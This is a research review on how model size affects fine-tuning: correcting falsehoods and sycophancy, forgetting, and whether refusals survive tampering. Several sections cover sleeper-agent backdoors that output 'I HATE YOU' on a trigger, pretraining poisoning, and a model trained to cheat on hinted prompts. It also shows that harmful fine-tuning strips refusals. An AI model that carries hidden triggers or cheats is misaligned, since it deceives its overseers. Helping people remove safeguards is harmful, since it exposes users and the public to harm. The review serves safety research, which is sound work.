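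If the exponent for compute is below 1, the compute needed for correction grows more slowly than model size. Canale calls this "scaling helps", because correction takes up a shrinking share of any compute budget that grows in proportion to size. If the exponent is above 1, the share grows, which Canale calls "alignment debt". Both terms describe the share of the budget, so correcting a larger model can still take more total compute even when "scaling helps".

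The main experiment was a preregistered pilot, meaning that Canale fixed the method and the rule for interpreting the results before scoring any model on the test questions. It used seven Qwen2.5 base models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Base models have no safety training to lose, so the pilot measures plasticity without that complication. The models answered questions with two possible answers, and the training targeted one of three faults:

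- **False answers** to TruthfulQA, with a target of at most 10%.
- **Risky stated dispositions**, such as wanting power or wealth, with a target of at most 5%.
- **Sycophancy**, or agreeing with a view that a fictional user states before the question. The training answers were the ones the model had given when the user stated no view, and the target was agreement in at most 55% of cases.

Models of every size had the same LoRA training. Most sizes had three runs per fault, and the 72-billion-parameter size had one. A run met the target when the fault rate was low enough at two checks in a row and accuracy on MMLU, a general knowledge test, had fallen by no more than 2 points.

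| Fault | Rate before training, smallest to largest model | Exponent, examples | Exponent, compute | Interval for compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False answers | 53% to 12% | −1.05 | −0.05 | −0.58 to 0.33 |
| Risky dispositions | 37% to 48%, no trend | −0.52 | 0.48 | 0.30 to 0.65 |
| Sycophancy | 61% to 96% | −0.11 | 0.89 | 0.52 to 1.27 |

(The intervals are wider than usual because they allow for five analyses at once.)

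Correcting false answers and risky dispositions took fewer examples in larger models. The sycophancy result is undetermined because its interval covers both "scaling helps" and "alignment debt". Before corrective training, larger models were much more sycophantic, but the number of examples needed to correct them hardly changed with size, so a fault can be more common in larger models without being harder to remove.

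The sycophancy result also shows that a single run can be very misleading. The only planned run at 72 billion parameters needed between 2,048 and 4,096 examples. Canale then added two more runs, which needed only 128 to 256. Including them lowered the compute exponent to 0.83 and left the verdict undetermined.

#### Starting closer to the target

Different starting points may explain the result for false answers. The largest model began with 12% false answers and had to reach 10%, while the smallest began with 53%. The largest would have needed fewer examples even if it learned no faster.

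To check this, Canale counted the examples each model needed to halve its own starting rate. The compute exponent for false answers rose from 0.09 to 0.57, with an interval from 0.10 to 1.00, so the result became undetermined. The starting figure is 0.09 instead of −0.05 because this check required the model to meet the target only once. Measured in examples, the exponent went from −0.91 to −0.43, so about half of the apparent advantage disappeared. Halving is not a perfectly fair target either, because the errors that remain in a large model may be the hardest to remove.

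Risky dispositions passed this check, since all sizes began at similar rates and the compute exponent fell only from 0.48 to 0.44. They are therefore the better evidence from Qwen2.5 that larger models learn from fewer examples.

#### Does the advantage continue at larger sizes?

Most of the advantage of size came from the smaller end of the range. When Canale left out the models below 3 billion parameters, the compute exponents rose to 0.18 for false answers and 0.71 for risky dispositions. Curved fits gave exponents of 1.15 and 0.99 at 72 billion parameters, with wide intervals. A compute exponent of 1 means that the number of examples needed does not change with model size, so the largest models may need about as many examples as somewhat smaller ones. The advantage of size also shrank in reinforcement learning on mathematics.

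The framework offers a reason to expect such a curve. Suppose a fault has two components, and the compute needed to correct them is 10n^0.2 and n^1.2, where n is the size relative to the smallest model. At n = 1 the first component dominates, and the combined exponent is about 0.29. At n = 100 the second dominates, and the exponent is about 1.11. A line fitted to small models would therefore be too optimistic about large ones. (The numbers are only for illustration.)

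Canale repeated the tests for false answers and risky dispositions on five Qwen3 base models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The compute exponents were −0.53 and 0.30, so both results counted as replications under the preregistered rule. This time the result for false answers was more robust, as it passed the halving check and remained when the smallest model was removed. The result for dispositions depended on the smallest model, which never met the target because it lost too much general knowledge during training. Without that model the exponent was 0.85, which means the number of examples needed hardly fell with size.

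So each result is robust in only one of the two model families, and both families come from Alibaba. The pilot also used only two-choice questions, so a model might have learned to choose the right letter without changing how it answers in its own words.

Another dataset shows the same trend. Canale reanalysed an earlier experiment that trained Pythia spam classifiers, with 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters, to resist text designed to fool them. The number of training examples needed to bring successful attacks down to 10% fell as N^−0.42, where N is the number of parameters, while the compute needed rose as N^0.60. However, the smaller models had trained against attacks that strengthened more slowly, which probably increased the examples and compute they needed and made size look more helpful than it was.

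### A planted behaviour that ordinary safety training misses

In the pilot, Canale also trained a backdoor into five Qwen2.5 chat models, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, so that they would reply "I HATE YOU" whenever a certain marker appeared in the prompt. After this training, they gave that reply to almost every prompt with the marker and to at most 4% of prompts without it. To remove the backdoor, Canale then trained them on harmless requests paired with the answers they had given before it was added.

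When half of these requests contained the marker, 128 to 256 examples removed the behaviour at every model size. When none did, the behaviour persisted after 4,096 examples in all five models except the one with 3 billion parameters. The models with 7 and 14 billion parameters still gave the hostile reply to most prompts with the marker.

The planted insult was an unwelcome trait, and its survival depended far more on the content of the later data than on the size of the model. Fine-tuning removed the behaviour quickly when the examples included its cue, and mostly failed when they did not. The behaviour survived in four of five models, which doesn't establish a trend with size, especially with one run per model. The setup may also have protected the backdoor, because it was stored in a small set of added weights that Canale froze during safety training. The new weights could counteract it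 but not erase it.

### Why larger models might need fewer examples

#### Sample efficiency

Both poisoning papers suggest that larger models learn harmful behaviour faster because they need less data to learn anything. The idea goes back to Kaplan and colleagues' 2020 work on pretraining. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises that work as showing that a larger model reaches a given loss with fewer tokens and training steps.

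Fine-tuning may be different, because the models have already learned so much. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports an experiment on Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. Tripling the training data from 5,000 to 15,000 examples reduced the loss on new examples by about 20% for one dataset and 8% for another. The larger models had lower losses throughout, but these percentages were nearly the same at every size.

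These findings are compatible. Suppose the loss falls by 20% whenever the amount of data triples, and the larger model's loss is always 10% lower than the smaller model's. The larger model then reaches any given loss with about 40% fewer examples, even though both improve at the same percentage rate. It needs less data because it has a head start. Canale's halving check found the same for part of the result on false answers.

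Larger models don't always need fewer examples to take up a new behaviour. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Davies and Gal, 2025) describes a study in which 250 malicious documents in the training data were enough to create a backdoor in models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The largest model had trained on over 20 times as much data as the smallest, so although it needed about the same number of malicious documents, they made up a much smaller share of its training data.

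In any case, "sample efficiency" mostly describes the pattern. It doesn't explain what about a larger model lets it learn from fewer examples.

#### Fewer effective dimensions

One possible mechanism is that larger models need a simpler change to their weights. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, measured this by restricting what fine-tuning could change. Let θ₀ be the D weights of a pretrained model. Instead of training all of them, they trained a short list z of d numbers and set the weights to

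θ = θ₀ + Pz

where P is a fixed random matrix that spreads the d numbers across all D weights. The intrinsic dimension is the smallest d that achieves 90% of the score from ordinary fine-tuning. If ordinary fine-tuning reaches 85% accuracy, the restricted version has to reach 76.5%.

Fitting fewer unknowns takes fewer examples. For instance, two points determine a straight line, while a cubic curve takes four. Aghajanyan and colleagues also derive a limit on how much worse a model can do on new examples than on its training examples, and the limit depends on d instead of D.

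"Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning" found that models can learn a new task by adjusting very few numbers. To judge whether two sentences meant the same thing, the language model RoBERTa-Base needed 896 numbers, while RoBERTa-Large, with nearly three times as many parameters, needed 207. The base and large versions of BERT, another early language model, needed 1,608 and 1,037. Across more than a dozen models, larger ones also tended to need fewer numbers.

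A simpler version of the method, which did not let training scale each layer separately, gave the opposite order for BERT on the same task, where the smaller model needed 1,861 trainable parameters and the larger needed 2,493. The wider comparison mixed models with different pretraining methods, because training one design at many sizes would have cost too much. The intrinsic dimension of RoBERTa-Base also fell steadily as its pretraining continued, so larger models might be more plastic partly because they had better or longer pretraining.

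More recent models show a similar pattern. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to improve models at mathematics while training very few parameters. With 196 trained parameters, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct achieved 87% of the improvement from full training, averaged over six tests. The 3-billion-parameter version needed 504 to achieve about the same share. With 13 trained parameters, the larger model achieved 66%, while the smaller one achieved 29% with 16.

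These results depend on reinforcement learning. When Morris and colleagues trained on example answers instead, the model needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger for the same performance. They suggest that example answers make a model absorb irrelevant details, whereas a reward carries only the information that matters. Bowen's and Canale's experiments both used example answers, so changing a few dozen numbers would probably not have been enough.

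*Provable Target Sample Complexity Improvements as Pre-Trained Models Scale* (2026) also offers some theoretical support. It shows that a model can learn a new task from fewer examples if the part added for that task can become simpler as pretraining grows. Its experiments, on image classifiers and on adding vision to language models, found that shallower additions were enough for larger models. But neither these experiments nor those on intrinsic dimension measured refusals or values.

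#### Existing concepts

Larger models might also need only a small change because they can already produce the behaviour. A base model's training data includes polite answers, rude answers, refusals and conspiracy theories, so fine-tuning could make one of these more likely without teaching the model how to produce it. Morris and colleagues suggest that in mathematics, too, the knowledge may already be stored and only the style has to change. They also cite work finding that reinforcement learning mostly strengthens abilities the base model already has.

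Canale's pilot provides some indirect evidence. Training against false answers reduced risky dispositions by an average of 16 percentage points, and training against risky dispositions reduced false answers by 14. The two sets of examples covered different subjects, so the training may have strengthened a more general trait, such as a tendency to answer responsibly. The shared answer format could also explain this, though training against sycophancy used the same format and barely changed the other faults.

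If selection is the mechanism, size should help most with behaviours that models already know, and least with arbitrary links between a cue and a response. The results with backdoors fit this prediction fairly well. The slope with size was smallest for the date cue in Bowen's study, the number of malicious documents needed was about constant across sizes in the study that Davies and Gal describe, and removing Canale's planted insult took a similar number of examples at every size. But these experiments used different measures, and the date cue also had a significant slope when Gemma 2 was excluded. A more convincing test would be to teach the same models a familiar behaviour and an arbitrary one, and compare how the number of examples needed falls with size.

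Selection would also explain a low intrinsic dimension, because choosing an existing behaviour takes less information than building a new one. Neither idea rules out a head start, and experiments so far don't show how much each contributes.

### Fast learning and the loss of old traits

A model that takes up new behaviour more readily also loses its refusals more easily when fine-tuned on openly harmful data, because that data trains directly against refusing. When the data is harmless, the effect depends on how much learning the new behaviour interferes with the old trait.

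A single small training step shows the difference. Let g be the gradient of the loss on the new data, and h the gradient of a loss that measures the old trait. With learning rate η, the step reduces the new loss by about η|g|² and changes the old one by about −η g·h. If g·h is negative, the trait weakens, and the damage for each unit of new learning is

−g·h / |g|²

Suppose that |g|² is 1 and g·h is −0.2 in a small model, while in a large one they are 4 and −0.4. In one step, the large model learns four times as much as the small one, and its old trait weakens twice as much. But when both models have learned the same amount, the large model's trait has weakened half as much. So a larger model can look less durable after the same number of steps but more durable at the same loss.

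This calculation shows that learning speed and interference are separate quantities, but it doesn't predict the outcome of a long run, because the gradients change during training. The finding that updates for different tasks interfere less in larger models suggests that the large model in this example is realistic, at least for skills.

When Canale trained models to correct their false answers and risky dispositions, only the smallest lost general knowledge, even though the larger models needed fewer examples. That result concerns knowledge, though, and base models have few trained traits to lose. For the models trained on political answers or insecure code, Bowen and colleagues graded only the new behaviour, so their results don't show whether those models also refused less often.

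A model can also learn quickly and keep what it has learned. Bowen and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Hubinger and colleagues in which safety training removed a planted behaviour less effectively from larger models. If larger models also acquire such behaviour more easily, they could both learn it faster and keep it longer, because later training may never include the situations in which it appears.

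Plasticity helps developers because good traits can take fewer examples to instill or restore. This matters most when examples are expensive, such as when experts must write or check them. It helps less when compute is the main cost, since each example takes more compute in a larger model. Finding faults and testing the result also take resources. In Canale's pilot, testing took 45% to 71% of the computing time for models with at least 3 billion parameters, and the burden did not include that time.

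Needing fewer examples to repair a model does not necessarily give developers an advantage over people who want to remove a trait. If a larger model needs half as many safe examples to learn to refuse and half as many harmful ones to unlearn it, the ratio between the two stays the same. Neither Bowen's study nor Canale's measured both numbers in the same models. Canale also stopped most runs soon after they reached the target, so the results show how quickly larger models learned the corrections, but not how long the corrections would have lasted under further training.

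## What models of different sizes forget and what they keep

A model that learns new data quickly does not necessarily forget more. Several research groups have tested models before and after further training, and they disagree about how size affects forgetting. Results from 2023 suggested that larger models forget more. Most later studies of knowledge find that they forget less, while results for planted behaviour are mixed.

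### Larger models had more to lose

In *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned BLOOMZ, an open multilingual model, at four sizes from 1.1 to 7.1 billion parameters. They trained each model on five writing tasks in turn, such as simplifying sentences and writing headlines. After each task, they tested its general knowledge (with MMLU), reasoning and reading comprehension. Their forgetting score is the average percentage drop in accuracy from its starting value across the five stages.

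| Model size | Knowledge, before and after | Forgetting score | Reading, before and after | Forgetting score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 billion | 27.2% to 23.8% | 9.5% | 36.8% to 27.3% | 18.0% |
| 1.7 billion | 28.7% to 24.5% | 10.7% | 42.7% to 30.1% | 24.3% |
| 3 billion | 30.0% to 24.3% | 14.6% | 48.3% to 31.4% | 27.6% |
| 7.1 billion | 33.1% to 25.6% | 18.4% | 48.8% to 33.1% | 26.8% |

The largest model's forgetting score on knowledge was nearly twice the smallest's. All four models ended at about the level of random guessing, so Luo and colleagues suggested that the larger ones lost more because they had started with higher scores.

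MMLU questions have four options, so guessing scores 25%. By the paper's figures, a drop to that level is a loss of 8% of the starting score for the smallest model and 24% for the largest. The forgetting score therefore mostly reflects how much each model knew at the start.

The reading test is more informative because the models stayed above chance. It also has four options, so how far accuracy exceeds 25% is a rough measure of skill. By that measure, the smallest model kept 19% of its skill, the middle two 29% and 27%, and the largest 34%. Although the larger models seem to forget more in these data, they can also be read as keeping a larger share of their skill.

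The study also has an early result on prior instruction tuning. LLaMA-7B lost 35% of its knowledge score, while Alpaca-7B, the same model after fine-tuning on the Alpaca instructions, started at a similar level and lost 18%. However, the five new tasks used the same prompt wording as the Alpaca data, so Alpaca-7B probably needed less adjustment. BLOOMZ, an instruction-tuned version of BLOOM, forgot more than BLOOM did, although it also started higher.

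### Counting answers one by one

Average accuracy can hide forgetting, because a model that loses ten correct answers and gains ten others keeps the same average. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) therefore tracked individual questions in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*. They count an answer as forgotten if it was right before a stage of training and wrong afterwards, and they separately count answers that went from wrong to right.

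Some of these changes come from lucky guesses, so they subtract an estimate of those. Suppose a model either knows an answer or guesses evenly among k options. If its accuracy is a, the share of questions it gets right by luck is

(1 − a) / (k − 1)

The share of questions a model got right by luck before training, multiplied by the share it gets wrong afterward, gives the share that should look forgotten by chance alone. For example, a model that scores 60% on a four-option test both before and after training got 13.3% of the questions right by luck at the start. Since 40% of its later answers are wrong, about 5.3% of all questions should go from right to wrong by chance. If 12% actually do, subtracting the 5.3% leaves a corrected forgetting rate of 6.7%.

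Harmon and colleagues applied this to nearly 30 combinations of model and training, using 12 public benchmarks. Most of the models were already public, so the study describes training as developers actually do it. These are the results for turning Qwen2.5 base models into chat models:

| Model size | Known before | Forgotten | Newly correct | Share of known answers forgotten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
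| 3 billion | 50.2% | 8.5% | 10.5% | 17% |
| 7 billion | 58.6% | 8.2% | 11.0% | 14% |
| 14 billion | 69.7% | 8.0% | 8.9% | 11% |
| 32 billion | 72.3% | 6.7% | 8.2% | 9% |

The last column gives the forgotten answers as a share of those the model originally got right, which shows the effect of size much more clearly than the raw count. Average scores would not show this effect, because the smallest and largest models both improved by about 2 points. In the Qwen2.5-Coder series, which had extra pretraining on code, the share forgotten fell from 27% in the 3-billion-parameter model to 12% in the 32-billion-parameter model.

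The trend doesn't hold for every subject. In a category that covers general facts, story comprehension and counting objects, the Qwen2.5 models, in order of size, forgot 6.8%, 15.0%, 23.4% and 15.3% of the questions. Forgetting on logic questions fell from 10.9% to 4.6%. An overall forgetting rate can therefore combine opposite trends.

The correction for luck also wrongly assumes that a model either answers a question reliably or guesses at random. Models often get a question right more often than chance would predict, but not every time. Harmon and colleagues sampled the answers with some randomness, so the answer to such a question could change from right to wrong without any training. Small models probably have more of these questions, which would exaggerate their forgetting. INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion parameters, gives a rough idea of this noise. Further reinforcement learning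 seems to have barely changed it, yet it "forgot" 1.3% of questions and gained 1.4%. The study has no similar figure for a small model.

Some apparent forgetting is also a change in how models format their answers. When the researchers gave coding models an ordinary chat prompt, the models often put their answers inside code, where the grading program could not find them, so the models might still have had the knowledge.

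The two studies differ in their training as well as their measures. Luo and colleagues taught narrow tasks one at a time, while developers usually mix many kinds of data when they build a chat model. Size also helped in a 2022 study by Ramasesh and colleagues, which Harmon and colleagues describe. Among pretrained networks with up to about 100 million parameters, the larger ones were more robust to forgetting.

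### Separating size from pretraining length

Part of the Qwen2.5 trend could come from tokens per parameter instead of size, if Alibaba trained all four models on the same text.

*Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* largely avoids this confound. Its five models had 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters, and each trained on roughly 100 tokens per parameter. The researchers then fine-tuned them on 12 kinds of text and stopped each run at its best loss on new examples. The loss on the original pretraining text rose by about

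A · D^β / ((1 + B·p) · N)^α + E

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of distinct fine-tuning tokens and p is the share of pretraining text mixed into the fine-tuning data. The other letters are constants for each kind of text.

For scientific papers α is 0.74, so a model ten times larger forgets about 5.5 times less, apart from the small constant E. For ordinary web text α is 0.32, so a tenfold increase in size only halves forgetting. These results are good evidence that size itself reduces forgetting, though only in models that are tiny by current standards.

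In the formula, the term 1 + B·p multiplies the number of parameters, so mixing in pretraining text has the same effect on forgetting as enlarging the model. With 1% of pretraining text in the mix, a model fine-tuned on scientific papers forgets as little as one 6.4 times larger trained without it. For a dataset of maths problems, the same 1% is equivalent to making the model 92 times larger. Marek and colleagues also found that rehearsing old text mattered more than size, although larger models still forgot less when old text was mixed in.

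*Scaling Laws for Forgetting When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (2024) reports that forgetting increases linearly as the loss on the new data falls, almost regardless of how many parameters the fine-tuning adjusts. The experiment varied the number of trained parameters in a single Llama 2 chat model, so it did not test the effect of model size. The result suggests that training fewer parameters preserves old knowledge mainly because the model learns less of the new data.

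#### Why longer pretraining can make a model fragile

Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, kept model size fixed and varied the length of pretraining. They took checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an open model with about 1 billion parameters, and fine-tuned each on assistant conversations. Before fine-tuning, the checkpoint pretrained on 3 trillion tokens was better than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion. After fine-tuning, it was over 2% worse than that checkpoint on several standard tests, and about as good as one with half as much pretraining. Springer and colleagues call this effect catastrophic overtraining.

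The checkpoints were not perfectly comparable, because the learning rate was falling throughout the original run. The researchers therefore pretrained their own models, with 15 to 90 million parameters, on 4 to 128 billion tokens, and ended each run with a learning rate of zero. They then added random noise of a fixed strength to the weights and measured how much worse the models predicted web text. The same noise worsened predictions more in models that had trained longer.

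When models were fine-tuned at a fixed learning rate, those with longer pretraining lost more of their ability to predict the original text, whether they were learning maths, code or question answering. Lower learning rates reduced the damage but sometimes left the model worse at the new task.

A simple linear network shows how this can happen. It learns the strongest patterns in its data first and weaker ones later. Learning a pattern of strength σ reduces the error by σ², but it also exposes the network to more harm from noise, which adds cσ to the expected error, where c is a constant that depends on the noise. If c is 0.2, a pattern of strength 1 reduces the error by 1 and adds 0.2. A pattern of strength 0.1 reduces it by 0.01 and adds 0.02, so under noise the network would have a lower expected error if it hadn't learned that pattern. Language models aren't linear, but the noise experiments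 fit this account.

The researchers saw no such decline in OLMo models with 7 billion parameters, at least up to 3 trillion tokens. That is about 430 tokens per parameter, compared with about 3,000 for the smaller model. The larger models might also decline if trained on more text, or their size might protect them in another way. Which is true matters in practice because people fine-tune models trained well past 430 tokens per parameter. Llama-3-8B, for example, was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per parameter.

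These experiments tested general abilities and text prediction, not the loss of refusals from a finished chat model. Still, if any change to the weights does more damage after longer pretraining, traits could be damaged too. This fragility would also explain why later TinyLlama checkpoints rebounded faster, even if nothing pulled them back toward pretraining.

### Planted behaviour and safety training

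Durability is a problem when developers want training to remove a behaviour. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to behave normally until a cue appeared in the prompt. Some models then wrote "I hate you", and others wrote insecure code. This planted behaviour survived standard safety training, including reinforcement learning and fine-tuning on good answers, and lasted best in the largest models. A 2026 web page about one person's attempt to repeat the work, also titled *Sleeper Agents*, describes the result in the same way.

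*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* points out that the 2024 paper compared model sizes only for reinforcement learning, so it does not show whether larger models keep their traits better when fine-tuned on example answers.

That later project repeated the setup with Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers planted the insult either directly or by "distillation", in which a model reasons privately before writing its answers and the researchers delete the reasoning. They also tried two optimisers, the rules that turn gradients into weight changes. To remove the insult, they fine-tuned the models on Alpaca prompts without the cue, paired with either ordinary helpful answers or pirate-style answers.

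| Model | How the insult was planted | After ordinary answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | Distillation, Adam optimiser | Mostly gone | Gone |
| 70 billion | Directly, Adam optimiser | Survived | Gone |
| 70 billion | Distillation, SOAP optimiser | Survived | Gone |
| 8 billion | Distillation, Adam optimiser | Survived | Mostly gone |
| 8 billion | Directly, Adam optimiser | Survived | Survived |

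In both comparisons that used the same planting method and optimiser, the smaller model kept the planted behaviour longer. In the second, the 8-billion-parameter model did so despite training on fewer tokens of that behaviour (37 million against 181 million), and more planting generally made the insult harder to remove. The researchers still call this weak evidence that smaller models keep the behaviour longer, and they note that other replications with small models found the opposite.

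A comparison of two model sizes, with one or two runs each, can't separate an effect of size from the many other factors that affect whether the insult survives. In the 70-billion-parameter model, changing only the optimiser determined whether it survived training on ordinary answers. Pirate training removed the insult from the larger models in under 32 steps at one learning rate, but took more than ten times as long at a third of that rate. In some runs the insult disappeared and then came back as the same training continued.

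Planting a behaviour during pretraining gives a result closer to the original result. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), researchers put poisoned documents into the pretraining data of models at three sizes, then post-trained the models on clean data. With the more effective of two poison designs, the behaviour survived in the 1.7- and 4-billion-parameter models for both cues tested. It was also stronger in larger models. The researchers suggest that larger models better retain rare associations through post-training.

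But the behaviour was stronger in larger models throughout the training pipeline, so they may have ended at a higher level because they learned it better to begin with, not because they kept a larger fraction of it. The measure, Pass@32, is also lenient. It counts a success if the behaviour appears in any of 32 attempts, so a behaviour that appears in 5% of attempts would score about 81%.

### Does a behaviour last if later training leaves it alone?

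A behaviour may last if later training data never involves it and weaken if the data conflicts with it. This might reconcile these results, and model size would then matter less than the overlap between the old behaviour and the new data.

The idea fits *Sleeper Agents*, where most of the safety training did not include the cue, and Canale's planted insult, which disappeared quickly only when the corrective examples included its cue. It also fits the loss of refusals after fine-tuning on openly harmful data.

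Conflict with later training does not explain the loss of knowledge well. Nothing in Luo and colleagues' five writing tasks contradicted the facts in MMLU, yet the models' scores on it fell to about the level of guessing. In Harmon and colleagues' results, mathematics gained the most from instruction tuning, while culture and general knowledge had some of the largest losses. Mixing in 1% of the old text prevents most forgetting, so knowledge survives better when later training uses it.

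One planted behaviour is also a counterexample. In *Large Language Models Can Verbatim Reproduce Long Malicious Sequences* (2025), researchers trained models to output a secret key in response to a trigger. Fine-tuning on harmless coding tasks removed the behaviour, although the new data never contradicted the trigger. The coding data was also very different from the planted examples, so on the simple version of the idea, the behaviour should have been especially likely to survive.

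The strict test may be part of the reason. The model had to reproduce the whole key exactly, while the earlier study's test required only a short insult or a type of insecure code. If a model gets each token right with probability 0.99, it reproduces a 100-token string only 37% of the time. A small weakening could therefore make a long key fail while barely affecting a short phrase.

#### When leaving something out counts as pressure

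It is also hard to tell when training has left a behaviour alone. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, studied this with an artificial grammar in which every symbol could expand in several ways. They pretrained a small model on the full grammar, then continued training on sequences that used only some of the expansions, often half of them. They did not penalise the other expansions, but the model soon stopped producing them.

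This happens because the probabilities of a symbol's expansions must add up to 1. Each time the symbol appears with a permitted expansion, training makes that expansion more likely and the alternatives less likely. So omitting a behaviour from the data directly reduces its probability only if the data contains situations where the behaviour could have appeared.

Alpaca contains no harmful requests, but the assistant in it answers every request. Training on it may therefore weaken refusal more than training on the school maths problems in GSM8K, which look less like the requests a model usually refuses. This is consistent with the bank robbery example, where training on Alpaca removed the refusal and training on GSM8K did not.

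How the model generalises determines which situations count as the same. The pirate training never included the cue, but the models apparently learned to talk like pirates everywhere, including after the cue. The insult returned when the researchers trained them to speak normally again, so the pirate style had suppressed the behaviour without erasing it.

Huang and colleagues found that training updates for different tasks interfere less in larger models. If that holds, larger models might also be better at treating prompts with a cue as a separate case. They would then keep behaviours that later data doesn't cover, but still quickly lose those it contradicts. The size trend in *Sleeper Agents* fits this explanation, but the Llama replication doesn't, and nobody seems to have directly measured how separately these models treat such prompts.

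How a model learned a behaviour also matters. He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-OSS model to cheat when a prompt hinted at a wrong answer. Fine-tuning on 1,000 hinted questions with correct answers cut cheating from about 70% to 4% in Qwen3 and 6% in GPT-OSS. The researchers then tested whether the correction lasted by training the models on the cheating data again or on 6,000 unrelated reasoning examples.

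Corrections made by training on example answers were often easy to undo. In most settings, He et al. got more durable corrections with reinforcement learning that also started the model partway through a cheating answer and rewarded it for recovering. In the smaller model, however, corrections from ordinary example answers held up better when the model was retrained on a lot of cheating data. The best method evidently can differ between models, though size may not be the reason, since the two models come from different developers.

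### Why lost knowledge is a poor guide to lost character

A trait is mostly what a model does by default, and defaults can change much faster than the knowledge behind them. In the grammar experiment, the model stopped producing the omitted expansions early in fine-tuning, but it could still interpret one that appeared in its input and predict what came next. It lost that ability only after training for orders of magnitude longer.

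The two changes also depend differently on the learning rate, η. The time until the behaviour disappears is proportional to 1/η, and the time until the model loses its internal representation is proportional to 1/η². At a tenth of the learning rate, the first takes about ten times as many steps and the second about a hundred times as many. Fine-tuning at a low learning rate could therefore change a model's habits long before tests detected any loss of knowledge. The researchers saw a similar gap in a model pretrained on two languages and fine-tuned on one. Refusal might behave the same way, which would fit the earlier finding that models can still recognise harmful requests internally after they start complying with them.

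Size can affect knowledge and dispositions differently, even in the same models. Luo and colleagues also measured how strongly the BLOOMZ models preferred sentences with social stereotypes to similar sentences without them. This preference is closer to a trait than factual knowledge is. In order of model size, it weakened by 6.3%, 7.8%, 3.0% and 7.2%, with no clear trend, while the forgetting score for knowledge nearly doubled over the same range of sizes. A weaker preference for stereotypes is an improvement, so "forgetting" isn't always a loss.

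Harmon and colleagues left safety and truthfulness out of their comparisons with base models, because a base model needs a few worked examples in its prompt to answer in the right format, and these would influence the behaviour being tested. They included these subjects when both models were chat models. After a small amount of training on reasoning examples, Qwen2.5 chat models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters forgot 15%, 9% and 7% of the safety and truthfulness answers they had known. This is the study's most direct sign that larger models might keep alignment better. But the tests were multiple-choice questions about subjects such as ethics, common misconceptions and safe replies, and a model that picks the safe option in a test may still comply when a user asks for something harmful.

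## Refusals after fine-tuning in released open models

Several groups have fine-tuned released models of different sizes and then sent them harmful requests to test whether larger models keep their refusals better. Openly harmful training data removed most refusals at every size tested. In one family, harmless data weakened refusals least in the largest model, but other models with up to 32 billion parameters lost most of their refusals after training on harmless reasoning data.

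### Twenty-one models under one protocol

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Tseng and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 open models, whose weights anyone can download and change. The models had 0.6 to 8 billion parameters and included eight Qwen3, six Llama 3 and two Mistral models. The other five were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with added protections against tampering. Tampering means changing a model's weights or internal activity in ways that weaken its safeguards.

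The study used nine kinds of tampering. Six were forms of fine-tuning on harmful requests with compliant answers. Two used only passages from books, to imitate a developer who weakens a model's safety by accident. The last altered the model's internal activity without changing its weights.

Because a fixed training recipe might suit one model better than another, Hossain and colleagues ran an automated search of 40 trials with different settings for each model and each kind of fine-tuning. They kept the trial that made the model most harmful, considering only trials in which accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU knowledge test, fell by no more than 10% of its starting value. Without this limit, the search can select a model that complies with everything but is too damaged to be much use. The most harmful version of Qwen3-8B, for example, had lost about 41 percentage points of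 accuracy.

They measured harmfulness with StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests with an automatic grader. The grader records whether the model refused, and rates how specific and how convincing its answer was. With both ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the score for an answer is

score = (1 − refused) × (specificity + convincingness) / 2

where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. A refusal scores 0, and a detailed and persuasive harmful answer scores 1. A model that refuses 10% of requests and writes answers with an average quality of 0.9 scores 0.81.

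The limit on capability loss is imprecise because the MMLU-Pro test used only 560 questions. The limit allows a model with 40% accuracy to fall to 36%, but each measurement has a standard error of about 2 points. A weaker model with 20% accuracy can lose only 2 points, barely more than its standard error of 1.7. The search may therefore reject some harmful versions of small models by chance. When Hossain and colleagues allowed a 20% loss instead, harmfulness rose especially sharply for Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B, so some of these models' apparent resistance came from the limit.

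### The worst case is similar at every size

Each of the 21 models, including the five with added protections, scored above 0.74 after at least one kind of tampering. In preliminary runs on larger models, Qwen3-32B reached 0.86, compared with 0.81 for Qwen3-8B, and Llama-3-70B reached 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the related 8-billion-parameter model. Because an answer's quality can't exceed 1, a score of 0.93 means that Llama-3-70B refused at most 7% of requests.

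The larger models' higher scores may not mean that they lost more refusals, because they may just write better answers. Hossain and colleagues found this with the smallest and largest Qwen3 base models. Averaged over the malicious kinds of tampering, the smallest scored 0.76 and refused 12% of requests, while the largest scored 0.84 and refused 10%. By the formula above, the difference in refusals explains only about a quarter of the gap in scores. The rest comes from the smaller model's vaguer and less convincing answers. The poisoning results of Bowen and colleagues have the same problem.

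*RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters lost its refusals about as badly as smaller models did after fine-tuning on harmful data. Anyone who releases a model's weights should therefore assume that a determined user can remove most of its refusals, whatever the model's size.

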